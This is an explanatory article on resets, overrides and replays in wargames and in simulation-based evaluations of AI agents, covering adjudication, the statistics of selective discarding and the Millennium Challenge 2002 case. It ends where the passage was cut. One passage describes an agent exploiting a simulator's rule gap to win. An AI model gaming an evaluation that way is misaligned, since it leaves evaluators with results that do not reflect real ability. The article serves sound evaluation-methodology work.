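# Reset and replay in adversarial simulation evaluations of AI agents

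## What a reset is and why organisers use one

A reset is any step the organisers of a simulated contest take to keep a result of the simulation from counting. For example, if an umpire rules that a fleet has sunk and the organisers find this hard to believe, they may put the ships back on the map, restart the turn, or leave the game out of the final report. The practice comes from military wargames with human players. It matters for artificial intelligence because researchers test AI agents (systems that choose and carry out actions over many steps towards a goal) by having them compete in simulations, and a reset changes what such a test measures. It can make the measurement better or worse, depending on what the organisers did and why they disbelieved the result.

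### Wargames and the people who run them

*War Gamers' Handbook* (Burns, 2013), a US Naval War College manual, follows the analyst Peter Perla in defining a wargame as a model of warfare in which no real forces move and the players' decisions shape events, which in turn shape their next decisions. Usually two teams oppose each other, with Blue representing the organisers' own side and Red the adversary.

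A third group, the control cell, runs the game and steers it towards its objectives. It includes the game director, the sponsor who asked for the game, the lead analyst and the lead adjudicator. An adjudicator, or umpire, decides what each move achieves. Many organisers call the control cell the white cell, but Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the college, distinguishes the two. He says control oversees the whole event, while the white cell plays the headquarters and units around the players. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022), the proceedings of a meeting at the college, records his distinction.

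In free play, each side may choose any action its forces allow, and either side can win. Many games are more restricted. Burns describes one-sided games in which the control cell plays the opponent without trying to win, and according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, organisers may constrain the opposing force to suit the game's objectives. By contrast, student officers in the Naval War College's Halsey groups play the same few near-future scenarios repeatedly, with Red and Blue acting independently and neither bound by doctrine.

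Designers choose how much freedom the adjudicator has. Burns distinguishes three methods, using terms that go back to a 1966 textbook by Francis McHugh. Under rigid adjudication, predetermined rules and data settle every result, as in chess. Under free adjudication, the adjudicators settle results by professional judgement, like the judges at an art show. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the rules and data produce an initial result, which the lead adjudicator may then modify or overrule.

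The semi-rigid method is the most relevant to resets because it can produce two results for one move. For example, a fleet may be sunk according to the results table, but the lead adjudicator rules that it survives, and only the survival goes on the map. A free adjudicator who finds an outcome implausible never announces it, so there is no rejected result to examine later. A rigid adjudicator has no authority to reject a result, so organisers who find it unacceptable must stop the game or change the rules. Semi-rigid games therefore offer the best chance to study overruling, provided that someone records the rejected result.

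The same three methods are used in AI evaluation, where one AI system often grades another. In the preprint *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) classifies a fixed scoring rule as rigid, a rubric that the judge may adjust within bounds as semi-rigid, and holistic grading as free. Epstein considers the common arrangement, in which the prompt contains a rubric and the judge picks the score, closest to free.

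### Measuring an agent by letting it compete

Researchers evaluate an agent in a simulated contest by giving it one side's forces, letting it issue orders against a person, a script or another AI, and recording who won, what each side lost and perhaps which rules the agent broke. Each complete play is called a run. The score, often an average over many runs, depends on the opponent and whatever decides the results, as well as on the agent.

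Charles Starkey of the firm Group W gave an example at the 2022 forum. His team used STORM, a simulation of air, space, ground and naval campaigns, for a 30-game tournament between an expert wargamer and a "centaur", a person advised by an AI. In the first turn, the unaided expert lost 94 aircraft and the centaur lost one. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause was excellent advice, a flaw in the air-combat model, or one poor decision by the expert, who had pulled assets back to defend the carrier and left it exposed.

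NATO Allied Command Transformation's definition of a wargame requires people to make the decisions, so a contest between two AI agents would not count as one. Its handbook says that wargames are limited because nobody can reproduce one, as no two groups of people decide alike. This limit applies much less to software. An organiser can start the same agent from the same position hundreds of times and count how often an odd result occurs. Discarding a run also loses very little, because the organiser can start another from the same position.

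### Five kinds of reset

In an invented battle, Blue has a carrier and nine escorts, Red has twelve small missile boats, and the game is meant to last six turns. In turn three, Red's boats emerge from a crowd of fishing vessels and fire together. According to the combat tables and dice, Blue loses the carrier and five escorts, and Red loses four boats. The control cell does not believe this result and can respond in five ways. Burns's glossary has no entry for any of them, so the names used here are just for convenience.

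- An *override* replaces the ruling. The lead adjudicator decides that the attack damaged the carrier and sank one escort, and turn four begins from there.
- A *restoration* leaves the ruling alone. Red did sink six ships, and the control cell then puts the six ships back so that turn four has a Blue fleet in it. The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise, put a fleet back in this way.
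- A *rewind* returns the game to the position saved at the start of turn three, and both sides give fresh orders.
- A *rerun* discards the game and starts a new one at turn one.
- An *exclusion* happens after the end. The players finish all six turns, Red wins, and the analysts leave the game out of their results.

Restorations, overrides and rewinds differ considerably in how much of Red's success they preserve. After a restoration, the log still shows six ships sunk in turn three. After an override, it shows them only if someone kept the first ruling. After a rewind, human players repeat turn three knowing about the fishing vessels, but organisers can return an AI agent to its state before the attack if they also clear whatever it has stored since. Some simulators already stop at convenient points. STORM, for example, has a standard checkpoint every 12 simulated hours, and either a person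 or agent-training software can supply new orders at the restart.

In a replay, unlike a reset, the organisers repeat play or rulings with some inputs held fixed, such as the moves or the dice. They don't need to strike anything from the record, and comparing the results shows how far the outcome depended on what they let vary.

### Five reasons for disbelief

"Implausible" can cover at least five complaints about the sinking of Blue's fleet, and the remedy for one is wrong for another.

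The clearest reason for a reset is a simulator fault, an error in the model or set-up that produces something the simulated world should not allow. Suppose somebody entered the boats' speed as 400 knots instead of 40. The organisers should correct the figure and rerun every game it affected, including those that Blue won and nobody complained about. NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that current simulations typically have no easy way to correct mistakes while they are running, and that workarounds may reduce the value of the analysis.

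Suppose instead that the speeds are right, but the organisers ordered Blue to stay in a small box near the coast so that the game would reach a landing by Wednesday. The result is a fair account of what happens to a fleet confined to that box, but a poor guide to what happens to one that can stay further offshore. Artificial conditions like this probably affect exercises with real ships most, because safety rules and real borders constrain them but, as Burns points out, do not constrain wargames. Sponsors of wargames also set limits, though, on geography, readiness or rules of engagement. The organisers can remove the condition and replay the turn, or keep the result and report the condition alongside it. Restoring the fleet is defensible if the rest of the programme needs one, as long as nobody later reports that the fleet survived.

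If the tables gave Red's attack one chance in twenty and it succeeded, nothing has gone wrong. Over twenty independent games, the chance of at least one such result is about 64 per cent. The remedy is to run more games and keep this result, because rerolling only the surprising results biases the average. But more runs are not always possible. In a typical five-day game at the Naval War College, briefings take up most of the first day and discussion the last, with one or two moves a day in between. Organisers who have assembled many officers for a game on that timetable may reasonably refuse to let one unlikely result waste the week.

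A reset does the most damage when it cancels an unexpected but legal move. Red hid its boats among fishing vessels, real boats could do the same, and nobody on Blue's side had thought of it. Thomas Schelling, whom Burns quotes, thought games were especially valuable for revealing such moves, because no analyst, however rigorous, can list the things that would never occur to him. But umpires also have the least experience to draw on when judging whether these moves are plausible. Pellegrino told the forum that much of the expertise in the room came from peacetime practice, and that he was not sure anyone could tell him how to repel twenty bombers from the sea. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the common methods become unreliable on novel problems with little data or experience, partly because organisers mistake adjudicators, who are the dominant players, for impartial controllers.

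A Cold War game that the political scientist Reid Pauly described at the forum supports his point. The game was recorded as one of the few in which players decided to use nuclear weapons. Red, playing the Soviet Union, had filed a pre-emptive strike as a contingency, but control carried it out without giving Red the chance to order it. One participant objected that control should have asked Red first, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it.

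To Blue, an exploit looks much like a clever move. Suppose that the simulator lets ships fire their defences only at the start of a turn, and that Red timed every launch for just afterwards. Organisers can learn a good deal from the sinking about the agent and the gap it found in the simulator, but nothing about real fleets, whose ships can fire at any time. They should keep the run as evidence about the agent and the simulator, fix the rule, run the contest again and report both results. Deleting the run would hide the behaviour that an evaluation of the agent may most need to detect.

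These cases are not always easy to tell apart. A fault distorts results whether or not anyone takes advantage of it, while an exploit requires a player who does, and the same coding error can be both. An exploit differs from an unexpected legal move in that it would not work outside the simulator, but an umpire may only be able to guess whether it would. Organisers can also check, with almost no effort, whether the control cell would have stopped the same result if Blue had achieved it in the same way. This matters because examining only Red's surprises leaves in place the faults that favour Blue.

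### What the game is for

How much harm an override does depends on the purpose of the game. Burns separates analytic games, which gather insights into a problem, from educational games, which teach, and experiential ones, which give players practice. Resets do the least harm in training. War Room's *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* describes a three-day game at the US Army War College in which instructors worked out results with the help of a large language model. They adjusted some outcomes to make students face particular situations, such as having to use resources to recover a disabled ship. Nobody was using the game to estimate how often ships break down, so the adjustments didn't spoil any data. Such adjustments can still teach the wrong lesson if officers come away believing that a fleet survives whatever they do with it.

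Surprises are much of the value a sponsor gets from a game that explores a problem, and an override removes a surprise before anyone has examined it. A game that tests a plan has the narrower purpose of finding out where the plan fails. Restoring Blue's fleet may be the only way to test the landing planned for turn five, but the report still has to record that the fleet was lost in turn three, or the sponsor will think that a plan that failed early worked. NATO Allied Command Transformation asks analysts to watch for games whose design almost guarantees the outcome the sponsor wants, for instance through a weak adversary team. Selective resets could have the same effect even if the design has no flaw.

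Measuring an agent is the most demanding use. Participants at the 2022 forum agreed that adjudication should create plausible rather than predictive outcomes, to give players something to plan against. Pellegrino went further, arguing that anyone who concentrates on what the adjudicators produce instead of the players' decisions is focusing on the wrong thing. In that tradition, an override does limited harm because the notes already record the decisions that led up to it. In an evaluation that reports a win rate, however, the outcomes are the data. Changing one Red win to a Blue win among twenty runs moves the rate by five percentage points, and dropping the run changes both the number of wins and the total number of runs. These effects are inferred from what each kind of game has to deliver, not from a controlled comparison of games with and without resets.

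### What the handbooks require

Burns's handbook gives the lead adjudicator the authority to overrule in semi-rigid games. It has no rule on who may order a turn to be replayed, and none that requires anyone to record a result that the lead adjudicator has overruled. Its list of documents to archive includes the proposal, the design, the guides and the final report, but has no separate entry for the adjudicators' rulings. It numbers repeats only for the beta test, the full trial of a game before the players arrive, where a second attempt is recorded as beta 2. The handbook describes itself as non-prescriptive and leaves much to the game director's judgement.

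NATO Allied Command Transformation's handbook, which is not an official NATO publication, does not prescribe a method of adjudication. It requires only that adjudication be credible to the players and to those who receive the results. But under its guidance, organisers should record the results and the reasoning behind them in every wargame, and should plan and pay for this in advance.

Epstein describes several other guides. The British *Influence Wargaming Handbook* of 2023 recommends that adjudicators state their confidence in an outcome and the rationale for it, and let a separate team attack their reasoning. The German armed forces' handbook of 2024 calls for rulings that are quick, consistent and open to the players. An older American study, *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), uses the term "hand wave" for events that break a game's own rules because umpires lose track of their assumptions.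 It recommends recording the main assumptions behind each assessment.

All this would help a reader understand why Blue's carrier survived turn three, but it might not reveal that, according to the tables, the carrier had sunk. To judge a reset, an outsider needs both the rationale for the final ruling and a record of the ruling it replaced. That record should give the original result, who stopped it and why, and whether that person already knew which side it favoured.

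## How discarding and rerunning change a measured result

A reader who has the rejected rulings can undo a reset and recompute the score. Without them, the reader can still estimate how much resets may have changed the score by guessing how often the organisers discarded wins and how often they discarded losses. This short calculation works for any contest that ends in a win or a loss.

### The selection formula

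Suppose that an agent wins a simulated battle with probability *p*. The organisers throw out a share *a* of its wins and a share *b* of its losses, and replay each discarded run from the start until they get a result that they keep. On any attempt, the chance of a win that they keep is *p*(1 − *a*), and the chance of a loss that they keep is (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). The reported rate is the share of wins among the kept results:

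reported rate = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

If the true win rate is 30 per cent and the organisers discard half the wins and none of the losses, 100 attempts leave on average 15 wins and 70 losses. The organisers then report 15 out of 85, or 17.6 per cent.

If organisers discard a fraction *a* of wins and a fraction *b* of losses, the reported odds (wins divided by losses) equal the true odds multiplied by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). When *a* equals *b*, this factor is 1, so the organisers lose time and precision, but the reported rate is still right on average, however many runs they discard. Bias comes from selective discarding, which means removing runs at a rate that depends on who won or on what the agent did.

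Different resets give the same 30 per cent agent very different scores:

| What the organisers do | Reported win rate |
|---|---|
| Keep every run | 30% |
| Discard half the wins and half the losses | 30% |
| Discard half the wins, whether or not they replay them | 17.6% |
| Override half the wins and record them as losses | 15% |
| Replay every win once and keep the second result | 9% |
| Replay every loss once and keep the second result | 51% |

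In the last case, the agent wins 30 of 100 games at the first attempt and 30 per cent of the 70 replays, for a total of 51 wins. Replaying the remaining 49 losses a second time would raise the win rate to 65.7 per cent. Evaluators could give a reasonable excuse for each replay, such as a dropped connection or an order that the agent obviously meant differently.

Running more games narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the bias. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard-error formula for win-or-lose scores. With that formula, 1,000 kept runs from the agent that has half its wins discarded would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 15 to 20 per cent, which is far from the true rate.

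With very few runs, a single discard can change the conclusion. If an agent wins two games out of five and the organisers drop one of the wins, its win rate falls from 40 to 25 per cent. Samples of this size are common. League and Dawson (2026) used just a few runs per case in the AI wargames they report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, and they complain that most supposedly analytic wargames they have reviewed did not adequately quantify statistical significance.

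This can happen even when organisers act in good faith. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn's *False-Positive Psychology* used computer simulations and two experiments to show how easily researchers can find statistically significant evidence for a false hypothesis when they can choose how to collect and analyse data without disclosing those choices. Deciding after a game whether it counts is a similar choice. No published study appears to have measured *a* or *b* for a real control cell, so the formula can give the size of the bias only for assumed values.

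### When discarding improves the figure

The examples so far assumed that every run was a valid measurement of the agent, but simulator faults can make runs invalid. In another invented example, a fault decides 10 out of 100 runs, all in Red's favour, and Red wins 27 of the 90 valid runs. Red's raw win rate is 37 per cent, but its true rate is 30 per cent. Removing exactly the ten faulty runs would give the true rate, so refusing to discard any runs is also a mistake.

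Reviewers are unlikely to be that accurate. Suppose they remove eight of the faulty runs, along with nine valid Red wins that looked just as odd. Red has won 20 of the remaining 83 runs, so they report a win rate of 24.1 per cent. The error was seven points in Red's favour and is now about six points against it, which is only slightly smaller. If they had removed eleven valid wins instead of nine, the error would have been larger than if they had removed nothing.

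Joseph Chretien, a retired US Army officer, turned his logistics board game into a program and simulated 1,000 campaigns. *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, 2026) describes a first version that measured supply routes in straight lines, as if convoys could drive straight through mountains. He also found what he calls "ghost trucks". Each time, he traced the odd behaviour to an assumption or a clash of rules, corrected the model and ran the campaigns again. Some decisions that had looked irrational made sense once he understood the supply constraints behind them. Deleting every strange run without investigating it would have removed these decisions from the results. Because he started from behaviour that looked wrong, he could have missed a fault that produced believable results.

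Publishing both the raw and the screened figures does not guarantee that the true rate lies between them. In the example, the true rate of 30 per cent lies between the raw 37 per cent and the screened 24.1 per cent only because the reviewers removed too many runs. If they had removed only four faulty runs, they would have reported 33 out of 96, or 34.4 per cent, and both figures would have been too high.

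Faults that favour Blue can leave both the raw and the screened win rates for Red below the true rate. Suppose that Blue wins 20 faulty runs that reviewers fail to flag, and that Red wins 24 of the 80 valid runs, a true rate of 30 per cent. Red's raw rate across all 100 runs is 24 per cent. If reviewers then discard four valid Red wins because they look odd, the screened rate is 20.8 per cent. Reporting both rates shows how much the screening changed the result, but the true rate can lie outside the range between them.

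### Exclusions that do not depend on the agent

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to leave patients out of a trial after randomly assigning them to a treatment. Fergusson, Aaron and colleagues (2002) argue in *Post-randomisation exclusions* that the main question is whether the treatment could have influenced the decision to exclude. In one trial of two drugs for patients whose hearts stopped in hospital, the investigators excluded fifty people whose hearts had stopped before they arrived. Neither drug could have affected where that happened, so excluding them did not bias the comparison. In a trial of epidural anaesthesia, some women in the epidural group never had enough pain to need one. Leaving them out would bias the comparison, because nobody can identify the matching women in the control group.

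By analogy, organisers can safely exclude runs for an error that was present before either side moved and that did not depend on which agent was playing. If someone loaded a file that gave the boats a speed of 400 knots in twelve runs, organisers can exclude all twelve. A decision to exclude a run because Red's attack succeeded too well depends on what Red did, so it resembles the epidural case.

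Many faults fall between these two. Suppose every run contains an error in the coastline data that only matters when an agent takes its boats close to shore. If the organisers delete the runs the error affected, the remaining runs are mostly ones where the agent stayed out at sea, and its win rate in those may be higher or lower than its overall rate. Correcting the coastline and rerunning everything avoids this problem.

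### Restored forces and remembered attacks

The formula does not cover a restoration, because the organisers keep the run but change what the rest of it measures. In the invented battle, after control restores Blue's ships, turn four starts with Red having four fewer boats and Blue's commander watching every fishing boat. Later play is evidence about Red's chances from that position, against an opponent who has seen the first attack.

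For instance, suppose that the ambush works in 30 per cent of games, and that without a reset Red would win only those. If Control restores the fleet after each successful ambush and Red wins 20 per cent of the restored games, Red's recorded win rate is 6 per cent. That figure measures neither Red's chance against an unwarned fleet (30 per cent) nor its chance against a restored and warned one (20 per cent). Organisers can avoid the confusion by scoring the ambush and the later play separately. The same caution applies to the play in Millennium Challenge 2002 after the organisers refloated the fleet.

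Restoring the simulated world does not restore the agents, which may carry information from the earlier play in their conversation history, in notes saved to files, or in weights altered by training between games. The 51 per cent figure for replaying every loss was calculated for an agent that starts each replay afresh, with the same 30 per cent chance of winning. If the agent remembers why it lost and wins half of its replays, the reported rate rises to 65 per cent. If only its opponent remembers, and the agent wins a tenth of its replays, the rate is 37 per cent.

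If organisers leave the memory in place, for example to measure how quickly an agent adapts, they should give every agent a second attempt, whatever happened in the first, and report the two attempts separately. To measure the original ability again, they need to clear the memory on both sides.

Replays from a saved position need fresh random numbers. The saved position often includes the state of the random number generator. If that state is restored too, and the agents always choose the same move in the same situation, each replay reproduces the original game exactly, so ten replays contain no more information than one.

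### Rare events

Many evaluations test for rare behaviour, such as an agent firing on its own side. If the behaviour never occurs in *n* independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If an event has probability *r* in each run, the chance of *n* runs without one is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for *r* gives a value close to 3/*n* when *n* is above 30. A hundred runs without the event therefore rule out rates above about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

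The limits can be uncomfortably high. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the corresponding calculation for tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. Testers need 299 independent trials to have less than a 5 per cent chance of missing a harm that occurs in one trial out of a hundred.

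All these bounds assume that any event that occurred would appear in the data. If the organisers discard nine in ten runs containing such an event as implausible before counting, 300 clean runs rule out only rates above roughly 9 per cent, instead of 1 per cent, by the selection formula with the event in place of a win. If they discard every such run, no kept run can contain the event, so the clean runs put no bound on its true rate.

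Readers can't tell this kind of zero from an ordinary shortage of data. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes tests that exposed language models to rare, random tool failures. At the three lowest failure rates, the first analysis found no failures in any of 90 groups of trials. With 50 trials per group and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, each group had a 95 per cent chance of containing none, so the zeros came from the sample size, not a change in the models. Readers could see this in the counts for each group but not in the overall curve. When organisers use resets, readers also need to know how many events the organisers discarded.

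Discarding a single rare event can remove most of the information in a test. Kaur compares two possibilities, that a model produces harmful output once in 10,000 prompts or once in 20,000, and supposes that testers try 520 prompts. Seeing no harmful output multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by about 0.97, which is almost no change, while seeing one multiplies them by about 1.95. So when the failure is rare, the run that the organisers are most inclined to disbelieve may be almost the only informative one. For harms that occur around once in a hundred prompts, a test with no harmful output is the stronger evidence.

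### Replaying with the same dice

Organisers can check a surprising result, such as a successful ambush, by returning to the position before it, keeping both sides' orders the same, and rolling the dice again 1,000 times. If the ambush succeeds in about 50 replays, the original was a one-in-twenty result and belongs in the data. If it succeeds in 900, luck is not the explanation, and the combat tables need checking. Organisers should not count these replays in the agent's win rate, because they measure only the chance of success from one position with one set of orders.

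Replay can also sharpen a comparison between two agents. A simulator usually gets its dice from a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of apparently random numbers. With the same seed, both agents can face the same weather and the same luck, and less of the difference between their scores is due to chance. Simulation specialists call this method common random numbers. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, give the formula behind it:

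variance of the difference = variance of A's score + variance of B's score − 2 × their covariance

Scores from independent runs have zero covariance. If shared randomness makes the two scores rise and fall together, their covariance is positive and the comparison becomes more precise without extra runs. The average difference stays the same.

Pairing runs by seed can make an estimate much more precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy of 100 households. With 22 shared seeds, the correlation between the paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, basic income lowered an index of wealth inequality by an estimated 0.039. Treating the 44 runs as independent gave a confidence interval from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018, so the effect could have been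 zero. Pairing them by seed narrowed the interval to a fall of between 0.027 and 0.052. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which kind of tax system the program learned, with or without the basic income. The outcomes of two agents that fight in different ways may be much less correlated, so pairing their runs may help less.

Agents tested with the same seed can still face different random outcomes. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, point out that many simulators draw random numbers from a sequence in order, so one extra draw shifts every later one. If agent A fires two salvos and agent B fires one, the number that decided the weather in A's game may decide a torpedo hit in B's. Each game is still a fair sample of that agent's results, but the two no longer form a matched pair. Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random number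 from the seed and the identity of the event, so that "boat 3 fires at escort 5 in turn three" gets the same number whatever happened earlier.

Even exactly matched random events can make a comparison less precise. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports experiments with an inventory model in which matching produced a negative correlation between the results and increased the variance. The same could easily happen in a wargame if, for example, a storm helped one agent by hiding its boats and hurt the other by grounding its aircraft. Organisers should therefore measure the correlation before relying on it.

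Resets also complicate paired comparisons. If the organisers discard agent A's run on seed 17, they have to drop agent B's run on that seed to keep the pairs complete. The remaining pairs are still a selected sample. If the organisers discarded A's run because A won it in a surprising way, the comparison loses a seed on which A did well.

### Branches from one saved position

Starting many runs from one saved position saves computing time, but those runs are not independent. If Red has lost most of its boats by turn three, it will probably lose in every branch. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction for groups of related observations, which it applies to students taught in the same seminar. The correction divides the number of observations by the design effect, 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within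 it.

With 10 branches from each of 10 positions, and a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same position, the design effect is 5.5. The 100 runs then give about as much information as 18 independent ones. For an agent that wins 30 per cent of the time, the margin of error grows from about 9 percentage points to about 21. Adding more branches from the same 10 positions hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 20 independent runs. Two branches from each of 50 positions would be equivalent to about 67. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. It is high compared with education research, where most values are below 0.20, but it could be even higher in a battle decided by one early exchange.

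This problem already occurs in ordinary AI evaluations. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which cites work by Messing, standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

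Organisers who branch only from positions where something implausible happened may learn little about the contest as a whole, even if their estimates for those positions are precise.

### Safeguards

Organisers can prevent much of the bias by deciding before the first run which faults will void a run, such as a server crash or a unit exceeding its listed top speed, and having a program check every run for them. Fergusson and colleagues ask investigators to specify foreseeable exclusions in the trial protocol, partly to discourage them from "tidying up" the data later. Nobody can foresee every fault. Chretien, for example, could hardly have written a rule against ghost trucks before encountering one. When a new fault appears, the organisers can write a rule for it, apply it to every run they have, and disclose that they added it late.

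For cases that still need judgement, Fergusson and colleagues require an independent committee to review every patient without knowing the treatment or the outcome, using only information from before randomisation. The closest equivalent in a wargame is probably a reviewer who sees the log only up to the disputed move, with the names of the sides removed. This is difficult to arrange because anyone who reads that a carrier sank can guess which side benefited. It may help to ask about the mechanism instead of the result, for instance whether a boat of this type could fire from within a crowd of fishing vessels. Including a random sample of undisputed runs in the review would also give a rough estimate of how many faults nobody had reported.

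The same rule should apply to both sides, though this does not make *a* and *b* equal. Suppose that agent A wins 40 per cent of its games, half of them by unconventional attacks, and agent B wins 30 per cent, all conventionally. A reviewer who discards every unconventional win, whichever agent achieves it, will report 25 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B, and so rank the weaker agent first. Plain favouritism is easier to test for. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a check that compares two samples from the same model, so there is no true difference to find. Organisers could similarly test for bias against a name by giving reviewers two batches of runs from one agent under different names and seeing whether they discard more from one batch. This test would not reveal a bias against a style of play.

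Organisers should publish results with and without whatever they discard. Simmons and colleagues proposed a similar requirement for papers, under which anyone who eliminates observations must also report the statistical results with those observations included. In an influenza trial that Fergusson and colleagues discuss, 255 of the 629 patients did not have influenza. The drug shortened the illness by 30 per cent among patients who had it, and by 22 per cent among everyone treated. Fergusson and colleagues want the figure for all patients to come first, because doctors have to prescribe before the test results arrive. For an AI agent that found an exploit, the equivalent figures are its win rates before and after the repair. Organisers should also report how many wins and how many losses they discarded, so that readers can estimate *a* and *b*.

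## Millennium Challenge 2002: the fleet that was put back

Millennium Challenge 2002 is the best documented case of organisers bringing back a force that their simulation had destroyed. Over three weeks that summer, the US military tested new ideas about warfare against a simulated enemy. Within days, the enemy had sunk much of the American fleet, but the organisers put most of the ships back and continued the exercise. The enemy commander, a retired Marine lieutenant general named Paul Van Riper, objected in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). He recorded both an expert's assessment of the losses and the ruling that replaced it. Readers need this kind of record to judge a reset. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a group that seeks the release of government files, the Pentagon took eleven years to declassify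 part of the report.

### The hypothesis and the promise of free play

US Joint Forces Command ran the exercise to test an approach it called rapid decisive operations. Myers (2002), then an analyst at the command, describes the hypothesis in the article *Millennium Challenge 2002*. It was that American forces could win quickly against "a determined 2007 enemy" if a stronger joint headquarters had a thorough assessment of the enemy and drew on every kind of national power. The assessment, called operational net assessment, was meant to identify where pressure on a country's politics, economy or army would have the most effect. Commanders would then choose actions more for their effect on the enemy's behavior than for how much they destroyed, which the command called effects-based operations. Because the hypothesis specifies a determined enemy, limits on Red also limit how well the exercise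 can test it.

The exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people and 42 linked computer models. Some units were real and trained at American bases, while the rest existed only in the simulation. Drawing on interviews with most of the senior officials, Zenko (2015) reports in *Millennium Challenge* that the Blue team, under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, had 350 people and the Red team had 90. Most participants took the Red team to represent Iraq or Iran. The command's analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes, defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept and did not include rejecting it.

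Van Riper had reason to want assurances after Unified Vision 2001, the command's exercise of the previous year, in which he played a landlocked power with 21 ballistic missiles buried deep underground. According to Zenko, the control cell told Van Riper at a crucial point that the Americans had destroyed all 21, although the Blue commander had never known where they were. The control cell had assumed that future sensors would find them, so the result could not be evidence that such sensors would work. The command nevertheless told Congress that the exercise had corroborated effects-based operations. When Van Riper complained, officials promised him that the next one would be "a free play and honest exercise". Just before Millennium Challenge began, General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, said publicly that the opposing force had "the ability to win here".

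Even so, the two sides started on unequal terms. Red could use only weapons it might plausibly own in 2007, while Blue had equipment, including an airborne laser, that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after that.

### Red strikes first

When play opened on 24 July, Blue's fleet was already in the Gulf. The organisers had skipped the fleet's deployment and refused Red's plans to lay mines and fire on American ships from merchant vessels during that time.

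Van Riper says he decided to attack because the United States had publicly adopted a policy of pre-emption, Blue had issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July, two attempts to open talks had failed, and a second group of amphibious ships was passing through the straits that morning. The dates suggest that he attacked on 27 July. Red fired missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, and sent in speedboats full of explosives. Couriers had carried the most sensitive orders, and airfield towers used flashing lights instead of radio.

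The attack overwhelmed Aegis, the system that Blue's ships used to track and intercept missiles. Zenko reports that Red sank 19 ships, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Bell admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy", and Van Riper told Zenko that the attack was over in "five, maybe ten minutes".

Blue had some warning. An intelligence assessment dated 15 July described Red's flights over water as consistent with training for a near-simultaneous missile attack on a valuable American ship. On 26 July, Red rehearsed over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft planned for the strike, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue.

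Gary Luck, the retired general who led the control cell, phoned Kernan with the news. Kernan's immediate problem was the live part of the exercise. Paratroopers and Marines had left their normal training to take part in a forcible entry, a landing against an enemy who resists. They were already waiting at Fort Bragg and Fort Irwin and off San Diego, and they had a 36-hour window for the landing. Without a simulated fleet, it would not have fit into the simulated war. "I had to do the forcible entry piece," Kernan later told Zenko. He ordered the control cell to refloat the ships.

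### Two counts of the same attack

Van Riper's account of the losses is more complicated than most retellings. A data system collected results from the simulation, including the missile hits. A retired naval officer then judged what the hits would have done to each ship. He had 30 years' experience in surface warfare and had commanded a unit that taught sailors damage control and firefighting. The control cell separately ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A table comparing the two sets of judgements shows that the control cell listed as fully operational several ships that the expert considered out of action, and allowed another to continue at 15 knots.

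The expert's total is difficult to establish because the Pentagon released a partly redacted copy of the report, and the sentence that should contain the total breaks off. The remaining text lists four amphibious ships among the losses, one fewer than Zenko does. The table also distinguishes ships that Red destroyed from ships it put out of action, so a total taken from it would not be the number of ships sunk. The familiar figure of 19 appears in Zenko's article and in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, a Washington Post story by Jones, the journalist who obtained the report. It is probably safer to read 19 as the number of ships that Blue could no longer use.

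Van Riper's most serious allegation is that the control cell got the number four by starting with the fleet that Blue needed and working backwards to the losses. He calls the cell's figures "re-engineered" and writes that it based them on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". (The JTF, or joint task force, was Blue's whole force.) He adds that there was a sizeable gap between the models' results and the control cell's rulings throughout the exercise, including for air and land forces.

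The episode therefore has features of both a restoration and an override. Kernan described a restoration. When a reporter said at a September press conference that Red had sunk the fleet, he answered, "True, it was" (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). The ruling that Van Riper describes is closer to an override, because it replaced the expert's longer list of destroyed ships with four. An analyst who later worked only from that ruling would think that Red's attack had destroyed a few lesser ships.

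Kernan's reason for refloating the fleet, to keep the landing on schedule, does not explain the lower count of losses. The organisers could have recorded the losses as the expert judged them and then returned the ships to play.

### The case for carrying on

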